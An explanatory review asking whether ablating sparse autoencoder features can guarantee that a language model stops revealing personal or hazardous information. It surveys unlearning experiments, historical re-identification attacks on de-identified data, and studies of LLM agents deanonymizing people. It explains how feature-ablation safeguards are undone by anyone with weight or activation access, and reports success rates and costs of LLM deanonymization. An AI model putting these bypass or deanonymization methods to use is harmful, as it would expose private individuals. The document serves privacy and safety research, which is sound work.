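# Can ablating internal features guarantee that a model no longer reveals protected information?

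## Feature ablation, protected information and what a guarantee would claim

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to continue the text it is given. In training it learns grammar and general knowledge, but also material that its developer may not want it to repeat, such as a private person's email address or the laboratory methods for making a dangerous virus. Training a new model without that material is expensive, so researchers look for machine unlearning methods, which change a finished model so that it behaves as if it lacked some data or knowledge.

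In feature ablation, a researcher looks inside the model for directions that become active when a subject such as email addresses or virology comes up, and sets them to zero while the model runs. In some experiments, the model then stops answering questions about the subject. But a regulator, or someone whose email address the model can reveal, may want an assurance that nobody can get the information out of the model at all.

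### How an ablation works

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token at each layer, it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Llama 3.2 1B, one of Meta's smaller models). The layers pass information through the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. The model predicts the next token from the final sum. Within one pass through the model, an edit to the sum at one layer therefore affects every later layer but no earlier one.

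A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. A model can represent more of these directions than an activation has numbers if the directions are only nearly perpendicular. A feature is one of these directions, and it tends to be active when a particular subject or property is present. To find features, the team trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

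A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the autoencoder learns for feature i. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activation. It adds up the feature directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its strength, and a constant d₀:

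D(z) = d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training reduces both the squared distance between h and D(z) and the sum of the strengths. The penalty on the strengths keeps all but a few features at zero on any given token, but it also makes the copy less exact. The part of the activation that the copy misses, h − D(z), is the reconstruction error, and it can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features failed to capture up to 35%.

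To intervene, a researcher picks some features, fixes their strengths at a value c, decodes, and adds the reconstruction error back:

new h = D(z with the chosen features set to c) + (h − D(z))

Setting c to zero is called ablation, and fixing it at another value, often a negative one, is called clamping. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of methods for steering models, gives this formula as Anthropic's usual practice. Templeton and colleagues applied it at every token position and left the error term unchanged. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, also keep the error term when they train a small network to turn features up and down. Both groups keep it because without it the model would run on an approximation of every activation and perform worse on unrelated text.

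Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, still drop the error and pass only the decoder's output to the later layers. They also scale down each chosen feature according to how specific it is to the unwanted text. The most specific feature keeps about 2% of its strength, and the least specific keeps all of it.

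Since D is a sum, most of the intervention formula cancels:

new h = h + the sum, over the chosen features, of (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

An edit to ten features can thus move an activation only along those features' ten directions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents sparse features as everyday development tools, describes a simpler version of this edit. The developer adds a fixed multiple of one feature direction to the activation, using a negative multiple to suppress the feature.

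An invented example shows what such an edit can leave behind. Suppose a model is about to give the email address of one of two people, Ana or Ben, and its activation has three numbers. The dictionary has an "email address" feature that points along the first number and a "business letter" feature that points along the second. (A real dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers.) The encoder computes the email feature's strength as the first number minus 0.5, and the letter feature's strength as the second number. The third number is 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, and no feature covers it.

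| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 3, −1) |
| Feature strengths z | 3.5 and 3 | 3.5 and 3 |
| Reconstruction D(z) | (3.5, 3, 0) | (3.5, 3, 0) |
| Reconstruction error | (0.5, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, −1) |
| New h, email feature set to 0 | (0.5, 3, 1) | (0.5, 3, −1) |
| New h, email feature set to −2 | (−1.5, 3, 1) | (−1.5, 3, −1) |

After the ablation, little remains along the email direction, and the model might well stop producing addresses. The number that distinguishes Ana from Ben is in the reconstruction error, so neither edit changes it. Dropping the error, as Hatua and colleagues do, would give (0, 3, 0) for both people and erase the difference at this layer, though in a real model another feature that wasn't ablated might also carry it. The arithmetic shows only that an ablation can leave information in place. How much it leaves in a real model has to be measured.

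### Two kinds of protected information

A personal record, such as an email address, a diagnosis or a date of birth, is short and either right or wrong, and a developer can at least try to find every training document that contains it. Expertise in virology or in breaking into computer systems, by contrast, is spread over thousands of documents, most of them harmless, and no one can say exactly which parts of it are dangerous.

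Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the target is a set of specific, identifiable data points. They are much less hopeful about hazardous knowledge. Chemistry that helps a weapon maker also helps a pharmacist, so deleting it harms legitimate users, and a model may rebuild a deleted procedure by combining harmless facts it kept. Even for personal data, they point out that the law treats deletion as either done or not done, while existing checks can verify it only probabilistically.

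A public test made of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures dangerous knowledge by proxy. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which academics and technical consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. Unlearning researchers report a model's accuracy on WMDP before and after their edit, usually beside its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A method looks successful if it lowers WMDP accuracy toward 25%, the score expected from guessing, and leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged.

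Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. They do not conclude that a model with a high score could help, because it may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that never learned the subject, but weaker for one that learned it and was then edited to lower the score.

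### Suppression and removal

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that are both called "unlearning". Removal aims to eliminate the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppression aims to keep particular content out of the model's outputs. The reference method for removal is to train a new model on a dataset without the unwanted material, because no one can find and delete a fact in the weights as they could a row in a database.

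Suppressed information may still be present in the weights and may surface in a later output. Removing information also does not prevent a model from generating it. A model that never trained on a certain phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like, and could generate that one. Bogen and colleagues also describe a developer who retrains a model without one person's data, the strictest kind of data deletion available, but keeps the data of many similar people. A user then supplies the person's address and demographic details, perhaps from public sources, and the model correctly infers something about the person's health from what it learned about the others.

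Protecting information therefore requires removing it in a stronger sense, so that nobody can obtain it from the model's weights or activations. Feature ablation does not do this. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) clamped biology features and tested the result on WMDP. They write that their method changes only the output and that the original knowledge is still in the weights. Hatua and colleagues warn that interventions like theirs "should not be presented as certified deletion".

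### Three levels of access

Suppression may still be good enough for some purposes. That depends largely on what an attacker can do with the model.

Most people can only send a model text and receive text back, through a chat window or an API (a programming interface), while the provider runs the model on its own computers. The provider can apply the ablation to every request. Farrell and colleagues expect their method to be useful in this setting, if anywhere. Li and colleagues, in presenting WMDP, propose a similar arrangement for unlearned models in general, with ordinary users getting the unlearned version and approved researchers getting the original. However, some providers let customers train a model further through the API, which gives those customers some of the power of someone who has the weights.

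A smaller group, including the provider's engineers, outside auditors and users of hosted research tools, can read or alter activations. Ablation protects information much less from them. If the edit happens at layer 9, the activations at layers 1 to 8 are unchanged, so someone with access can still read whatever the model had computed about the subject by then. Someone who can also change activations can reverse the edit.

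Whoever holds the weights has the widest access to a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a thief could copy a closed one. An ablation like the one in the formula above is an extra step that runs alongside the model and isn't part of the weights, so running the model without that step restores the original. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) acknowledges that anyone with the weights can trivially leave the step out, and restricts the method to closed models for that reason. A developer could try to write the edit permanently into the weights, which Hatua and colleagues mention as a stronger form of unlearning that they did not attempt.

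### What makes a claim a guarantee

Privacy vendors often make promises about protected information, for example that no one will be able to re-identify a person in a customer's database. NIST, the US standards agency, published its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in 2025 to help organizations judge such claims.

A guarantee in the strict sense is a proved bound on what any attacker in a stated class can learn. It has to specify the secret, the attackers covered, the side knowledge they may have, and the bound. For a four-digit office telephone extension, a hypothetical guarantee might be that no one who knows only the employee's name, sends the model up to a million questions and receives only text can name the extension with a probability above 1 in 5,000. Blind guessing succeeds 1 time in 10,000, so under this guarantee the model can at most double the attacker's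 chances.

Such a claim can be false if the attacker has side knowledge. Suppose an attacker knows that the employee's department uses extensions 4200 to 4299, and so can guess the right one 1 time in 100 before asking the model anything. A claim that no attacker can guess correctly more than 1 time in 5,000 would then be false, even though the model had disclosed nothing. A workable bound has to limit what the model adds to what the attacker already knows. Precise bounds exist for some secrets and some attackers. Differential privacy limits how much adding or deleting one record can change the probability of any output, and guardedness means that no predictor in a stated class can guess a concept from activations better than chance.

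A theorem about unlearning can fall short of this. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and uses sparse autoencoder features to detect when the model's output is heading into a forbidden subject, at which point the system answers "I don't know." The paper proves that the average leakage is at most the detector's miss rate times the largest possible leakage, assuming the replacement answer leaks nothing. But the average is over a fixed distribution of prompts and partial answers, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who chooses prompts. Even if the miss rate is only 1%, an attacker who finds one of the missed prompts can use it every time. The paper also reports three attacks, which changed the measured forgetting by less than 1%. That is useful evidence, but a different attack may succeed.

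A benchmark score is further from a guarantee, partly because it is only a rough measure of knowledge. In tests by Farrell and colleagues, Google's small model gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly (44%), but only 172 correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, found that three models all answered the same 405 questions (about 32%) correctly from the answer options alone. An edit could lower the score by disrupting these shortcuts while leaving the hazardous knowledge intact.

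Better questions would fix the measurement, but the score still could not guarantee that the model no longer reveals protected information. The score is an average over a fixed list of questions, asked in one format by a tester who does not try to get around the edit. It does not show how much the model would reveal to someone who phrases the questions differently, already has part of the answer, or has the weights. When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, they objected that earlier private evaluations tested only a few specific routes to harm, so poor performance on them did not guarantee safety. The same objection applies to WMDP, although it covers many more questions.

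## Case records: how de-identified data were linked back to people

Hospitals, insurers and companies that release records about people have long faced a version of this problem. They de-identify the records first, at its simplest by deleting names, addresses and account numbers, and assume that nobody can then tell whose record is whose. Since the 1990s, researchers and journalists have identified people in such records in several cases. Most used a linkage attack, matching a de-identified record to a named one through details that both contain.

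### The governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, held records on about 135,000 employees and family members. It deleted names and addresses and, believing the data were now anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Each record still had the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex, along with diagnoses, procedures and medications.

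Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, paid $20 for the list of registered voters in Cambridge, where William Weld, the governor, lived. The list gave each voter's name and address, along with the birth date, sex and ZIP code that also appeared in the hospital records. Sweeney (2002) reports in *k-Anonymity* that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. A hospital record with those three details therefore appeared to be the governor's.

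Birth date, ZIP code and sex together form a quasi-identifier, a set of details that can single a person out in combination even though none of them names anyone. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) showed this with the Cambridge voter list. It had 2 sexes, 5 ZIP codes and birth dates spread over about 100 years, which makes 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 voters. Many voters will therefore have a combination that nobody else on the list shares. From 1990 census data, she estimated that 87% of Americans, 216 million of 248 million, were probably unique on these three details. The figure falls to 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code and 18% with the county, according to a summary on the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* page.

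The 87% is probably too high. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with 2000 census data and got 63%. Even that is an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve with the three details alone, because the attacker also needs a named list that includes the person. In a later test, described by Schneier (2013) in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to put names to 241 (42%) of 579 Personal Genome Project participants who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex along with their DNA data. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

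In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones doubts that the voter list identified even the governor. He points out that the list covered only 55% of the roughly 99,000 people in Cambridge, so a man who wasn't on it could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. With 150 men, it is 66%. Barth-Jones concludes that the match had at best a two-thirds chance of being correct.

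This calculation is too pessimistic because it counts every man of that age as someone who might share Weld's birthday, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of adults in Cambridge were not on the list. If the same share held for 50-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code, only about 61 unregistered men could have shared his birthday, and the chance that none did is (364/365)⁶¹, or 85%. Barth-Jones is right that accounts of the case usually omit the remaining doubt.

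Barth-Jones's other, stronger objection is that the case was untypical, since few patients' hospital stays make the news. Weld had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. Newspapers named the hospital, described the tests and reported that he went home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had read these reports could find his record by its dates and diagnosis, without a voter list.

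Local newspapers report many accidents and assaults, and Sweeney later tested whether these reports identify ordinary patients. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, she matched news stories to hospital records that Washington State sold with the names deleted. She found the right record for 35 of 81 people (43%). *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a follow-up study in Maine and Vermont, cites the same count. Washington then tightened its rules. The details that identify a record depend on what the attacker knows, and a news story can work as well as a voter register.

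### Hiding people in groups

Sweeney's remedy was to coarsen the quasi-identifiers until nobody stands out. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values that appears in it appears in at least k rows. Suppose a hospital wants to release six records with k = 3. It cuts birth dates to years and drops the last digit of each ZIP code, which gives this invented table:

| Row | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
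|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1965 | F | 0213* | asthma |
| 2 | 1965 | F | 0213* | diabetes |
| 3 | 1965 | F | 0213* | chest pain |
| 4 | 1967 | M | 0213* | hypertension |
| 5 | 1967 | M | 0213* | hypertension |
| 6 | 1967 | M | 0213* | hypertension |

A neighbor who knows that Carol, born in 1965, is in the table can narrow her record down to three rows, and has a one-in-three chance of guessing her diagnosis. A neighbor of Dan, born in 1967, can't tell which row is his either, but can infer that he has hypertension because all three men have it. The 11-row example table in Sweeney's paper already has this flaw, since it includes a pair of women who both have hypertension and a pair of men who both have chest pain.

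A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive detail. The women's group above has three diagnoses and passes with l = 3, but the men's group has only one and fails. The hospital could fix this by merging the groups, with a shared birth range of 1965–1967 and no column for sex. Dan would then be one of six people with four different diagnoses. Hypertension would still be the best guess for him because half of the six have it, so stronger versions of the rule also limit how common any one value may be. An attacker may also have side knowledge. If Carol's neighbor knows that she has neither asthma nor diabetes, the neighbor can infer from the original table that she has chest pain.

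Each repair also makes the data less useful. Barth-Jones objects that k-anonymity distorts the relationships between variables that medical researchers want to study, and that the researchers often don't notice.

Both rules assume that whoever releases the data knows which columns an attacker could match against other information. Sweeney states this assumption and concedes that it can fail, because the data holder cannot always know what each recipient knows. She designed k-anonymity mainly against known attacks because nobody can foresee every possible one. Theorists later proved a general limit of this kind.

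### Search logs and film ratings

The assumption is hardest to defend for data that record what people do, because somebody might know almost any detail. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 657,000 users. It replaced each user's name with a fixed code, which kept each person's searches together, but it did not alter the searches. Reporters at the *New York Times* identified one of the users from her searches. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, consider this a weak test of de-identification, because the woman had searched for her own name and her town. Even so, AOL's chief technology officer left as a result, and the company released no more data of this kind.

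Netflix published film ratings by about half a million subscribers for a data-mining competition. It removed the names but kept the films, ratings and dates. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched these records against public reviews on IMDb. Their program compared the films that two records had in common and allowed for small differences in rating and date. It gave more weight to obscure films, since two strangers are less likely to have both rated them, and it accepted the best match only if it scored much higher than the second-best.

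El Emam and colleagues list only 2 people found out of 50, neither of them verified. The attack matters more because the attacker needed to know so little. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the method on random samples of 1,000 Netflix users. They took a few of one user's ratings, shifted about half of them by a star, moved the dates by up to three weeks, and tested whether the method could pick out that user's record. It was right more than 98% of the time with eight ratings, and 56% to 60% of the time with two. The full dataset would be harder to search because it has hundreds of times as many candidates. But someone who has talked with a colleague about films may well know eight of their opinions, and Netflix could not have coarsened the data on every film without making it useless for its competition.

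### HIPAA's two routes

Since 2003, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has set out two ways to de-identify a medical record. A hospital or insurer that follows either one may share the record without restriction. The Cambridge study shaped the rule. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the rule in 1999, it cited Sweeney's results as evidence that birth dates and ZIP codes identify people.

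The more common route, Safe Harbor, is a checklist. El Emam and colleagues reproduce its 18 items, which the holder must remove for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover
- dates other than years, and exact ages over 89
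- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), the holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone, alone or combined with other information. This condition doesn't limit what an attacker might know.

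The alternative is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical training examines the data and the likely recipient, then documents a finding that the risk of identification is "very small" (the department's words, quoted in the trade magazine For The Record). Sweeney has complained that the regulation doesn't define "very small". Deven McGraw, then a senior privacy official at HHS, replied in the Health Data Management article *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that the rule was never meant to reduce the risk to zero. It requires only that the recipient have no reasonable likelihood of identifying anyone.

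By that standard, the defenders of de-identification have a good case. Under Safe Harbor, Weld's record would have shown only his birth year, his sex and the digits 021, which he shared with 7,299 other people in an area of 1.25 million, by Barth-Jones's count. Sweeney herself estimated in 2007 that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out only 0.04% of Americans. El Emam and colleagues found 14 published attacks in which someone had actually identified people, and in 12 of them, including those on the governor's record, AOL and Netflix, the data had not been de-identified to any recognized standard. Those 12 show that careless de-identification fails, which few people dispute. (The authors all do consulting on de-identification, and El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, added that El Emam had founded a company in the field, Privacy Analytics.)

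Only one of the 14 attacks, a government-commissioned one, was on health data that met the HIPAA standard. *De-Identification and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA)* (Garfinkel, 2016) describes how the team took about 15,000 Safe Harbor records of Hispanic patients and found 216 that were unique by sex, age and three-digit ZIP code. The team also bought 30,000 records from a commercial data company, 84 of which were unique by the same details. Twenty of the 216 patient records matched one of those 84. The team checked the 20 matches against names, addresses and telephone numbers and found that 2 were correct.

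Defenders usually quote the rate of 2 in 15,000, or 0.013%. The rate of 2 correct matches out of 20 is just as important, because without the hospital's help an attacker would have had 20 names and not known that 18 were wrong. False matches are also common in other cases. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* lists an attempt on the UK Labour Force Survey in which 6 of 50 suspected matches proved correct with information from the web, and 14 of 50 with commercial data.

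The government's test, however, covered a narrow attack that used three demographic details and one modest commercial list. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tried other details, using data from a study of air and dust in 50 Californian homes. They redacted the data at least as heavily as Safe Harbor requires. Half the team tried to identify the participants without seeing their names, and the other half held the names and scored the results. The study data described each home, including its rooms and the year it was built. A property tax register, on sale for $35, listed similar features next to the owner's name. In one neighborhood the attackers correctly named 8 of the 32 participants (25%). When the team replaced exact birth years with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the attackers named only 1 of the 32, and nobody in the study's other two communities.

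The study was small, and the researchers chose data that suited the attack. The data did not come from a hospital, and HIPAA did not apply to them. But removing all 18 items on the checklist did not protect those eight people, because the checklist does not include the number of bedrooms in a house.

### Language models as attackers

For a long time, free text was safer than tables because identifying the author of a set of anonymous posts, though often possible, took an investigator hours per person. With language models that can search the web, this work now takes little effort.

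Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose real names they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarize each person's posts, then removed names, account handles and personal links from the summary but kept details such as employers and interests. They gave the summary to a model with web search and asked it to identify the person. The model named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

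The team warns that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn page have probably not tried to hide. They expect the model to find a smaller share of people in real use, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay similar. In that case, fewer than 90% of the names it gave would be right. The model wrongly named about 7 of every 100 people. If it still did so among more careful users but correctly identified only 5 in 100, more than half of the names it gave would be wrong.

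In a larger experiment, the same team used language models to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among 89,000 Hacker News users, again with direct identifiers removed. At a setting where 99% of the proposed matches were right, the models found 45% of the accounts. A version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method from the Netflix attack, adapted to jobs, schools and programming languages, found 0.1%.

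Researchers have also tried to link text to people who had not identified themselves. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out 24 scientists who discussed published work and matched 6 of them to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists, and their system named 11. They checked the matches by hand and judged 9 correct, since the other 2 transcripts contradicted the match in places. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true names, so the real success rate is uncertain. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it regarded the redaction as a courtesy rather than a privacy safeguard.

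To address the objection that the woman in the AOL case had searched for her own name, Ko and colleagues used a model to filter out search histories in which users identified themselves. From the rest, they chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and gave these to a model with web access. It identified 10 people whom the team could confirm from public evidence. On the Netflix data, GPT-5, a model from 2025, picked the right user from two ratings 79% of the time, well above the original method, and Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time. Both models worked from a description of the task in ordinary language, without a purpose-built matching program.

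Deleting more names gives limited protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of the sample. The 85% figure does not apply to interviews in general, because the people in the study had put a good deal about themselves online and the sample left out the hard cases.

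In the same tests, some open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the interviews without searching the web, so the side knowledge they needed was already in their weights. An instruction to respect privacy cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its search results.

The evidence on medical text is more modest. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard program to remove the HIPAA identifiers from 222,949 clinical notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to guess six things from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. BERT guessed sex correctly more than 99.7% of the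 time and did better than chance on all six.

The simulated attacker then looked up every patient who matched the guesses and picked one at random. The chance of success is the probability that all six guesses are correct, divided by the number of patients who match. For example, if all six were correct 34% of the time and 100 patients matched, the chance would be 0.34%. Jiang and colleagues let the attacker keep several likely values for each item, tried every combination of settings, and found that the highest chance of success was 0.34%. An attacker who always guessed the most common values had at most a 0.0091% chance, so the notes made success about 37 times as likely.

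These figures depend on the attacker holding a database of the hospital's whole patient population, which an outsider would rarely have. They may also be too low, because a real attacker would look for further clues instead of picking at random from the final group, and because BERT is tiny by current standards. Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to all 278 million urban Americans and write of more than 800,000 people exposed. That total is a poor measure of the actual danger because it requires a released note and a matching database for every one of them. Their results on predicting a patient's borough are more informative. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model scored 83 from the original notes, 78 from the de-identified ones and 59 from the diagnosis alone. Most of the information that revealed the borough was ordinary medical and personal content, which nobody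 could delete without making the notes useless for research.

Some data holders have responded by controlling access to records instead of editing them further. They keep the records on a secure system where approved researchers can analyze them but cannot bring in a second dataset to match against them. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 article, found no published method for identifying patients under such conditions.

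### Why the cases give no failure rate

One confirmed identification refutes a claim that nobody can identify anyone in a dataset. A hospital cannot use it to estimate how many of its patients are at risk, and attempts to calculate such a rate from published cases have not worked well. El Emam and colleagues averaged the 11 attacks that reported how many records the attackers had started with, and found that 26% of records had been identified, or 34% for health data. The 95% confidence intervals are very wide, from 5% to 48% for all the data and from 0% to 74% for health data.

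More attacks would narrow the interval, but the average would still combine attacks with different kinds of targets. The review counts the governor's case as 1 success in 135,000 records, although Sweeney was looking for one man and found him. It also includes a court case in which an expert witness identified 18 of 20 patients in a cancer registry. The choice of targets matters as much in recent work. In Anthropic's interviews, Li's rate was 25% among scientists who had described published research, while Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%.

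Published attacks are also a skewed sample of all attacks. Researchers may not write up attempts that fail to identify anyone, which makes the published success rate too high, but criminals and data brokers have good reason to hide their successes, which makes it too low. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished attempts with a 10% success rate would significantly lower the average, and they thought it plausible that so many exist.

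A failed attack is limited evidence too. The government's 0.013% is what one team achieved in about 2010 with three details and 30,000 commercial records. The material available for matching keeps growing, so the risk to the same patients can rise even if their released records never change. Li notes that some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews were describing papers still under review, and that their interviews may become identifiable once those papers are published.

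## Suppression experiments: how far ablating features lowers disclosure

Unlike the published attacks on de-identified data, suppression experiments on language models measure how often the protection fails, though only for a fixed list of questions. Researchers also test the edited model on unrelated subjects, because an edit that ruined the model would also stop it from revealing the protected information.

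### Clamping biology features

In 2024 Farrell and colleagues tried clamping on two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. They began with one feature from layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, which was active on text about natural selection and mutation, and one WMDP question that activated it. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping it at −5 changed little. The probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Its score on unrelated questions did not drop at any clamp down to −30.

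Zeroing a feature and clamping it at a large negative value change the activation by very different amounts. Clamping a feature of strength z at c moves the activation a distance of z − c against the feature's direction. The highest strength the team recorded for this feature on WMDP text was 10.88, so zeroing it moves an activation by at most 10.88, while clamping it at −20 moves it by 20 to 30.88. Zeroing removes the feature's contribution, but a large negative clamp also pushes the activation in the opposite direction and may work simply by disturbing the later layers.

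As a control, Farrell and colleagues used the biology features only as a trigger. Whenever one was active, they pushed the model's activations along the direction of a randomly chosen feature. In gemma-2-2b-it, this suppressed far less and did more damage. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, so the biology features in that model may have done little more than detect the subject.

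The suppression also depended on the order of the answer options. The model got the first question wrong in 19 of 24 orders, about what guessing would produce. For other combinations of feature and question, the number of orders it got wrong ranged from 2 to all 24.

### Why stronger suppression does more damage

A single feature affects only some questions, so the team then clamped 10, 20 or 50 at once in gemma-2-2b-it. They discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text, for example on more than 1% of tokens, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous biology text. The chosen features are still active on some harmless tokens, so clamping them alters the model's activations there too. With a 1% limit, 10 features can disturb up to 10% of ordinary tokens, and 50 features up to 50%.

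Stronger clamps move the activation at each of these tokens further, and the shifts combine when several features are active on the same token. If k feature directions are perpendicular and the shift along each has length s, the total shift has length s√k, so clamping four active features at −20 moves the activation by at least 40.

Consistent with this account, clamping 10 features harmed the model's predictions on general web text less than clamping 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues also compared their method with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which the WMDP team introduced with its benchmark. RMU retrains some of the model's weights so that hazardous text produces activations in an arbitrary direction, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. Clamping lowered WMDP scores about as much as RMU did, but it hurt performance on unrelated questions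 more. Farrell's team concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have to improve a great deal.

In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested much stronger suppression by adding a large negative multiple of a cybersecurity feature's direction to the activations of gemma-2-2b-it. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions, MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test of truthful answers) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

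| Multiple added | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| −200 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0 | 0 |
| −500 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 0 | 0 |

At −500, the WMDP and MMLU scores are both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model has lost the ability to answer four-choice questions on any subject, so the low WMDP score is no evidence that the edit suppressed cybersecurity knowledge in particular. This version of steering is unusually crude because Wang and colleagues' formula adds the same push whether or not the feature is active, whereas Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature only where it was active.

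### Email addresses

The lowest disclosure rates come from a test on personal data. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) further trained the models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B on public staff emails from the energy company Enron. They asked for the email addresses of 3,300 people, using four prompts per person, such as "The email address of [name] is". They counted a leak only if the model produced the correct address.

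To choose where to intervene, they trained a probe at each layer of Gemma to tell text with email addresses from text without, and picked layer 9, where the probe was right 94.7% of the time. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on that layer and ranked the features by their strength on 1,538 Enron passages containing email addresses. Each time the model generated a new token, they set the top-ranked features to zero at the latest existing token. For comparison, they also zeroed individual numbers in the activation, without an autoencoder. They measured utility as the average accuracy on three question-answering tests.

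| Number set to zero | Leakage, features | Utility, features | Leakage, single numbers | Utility, single numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
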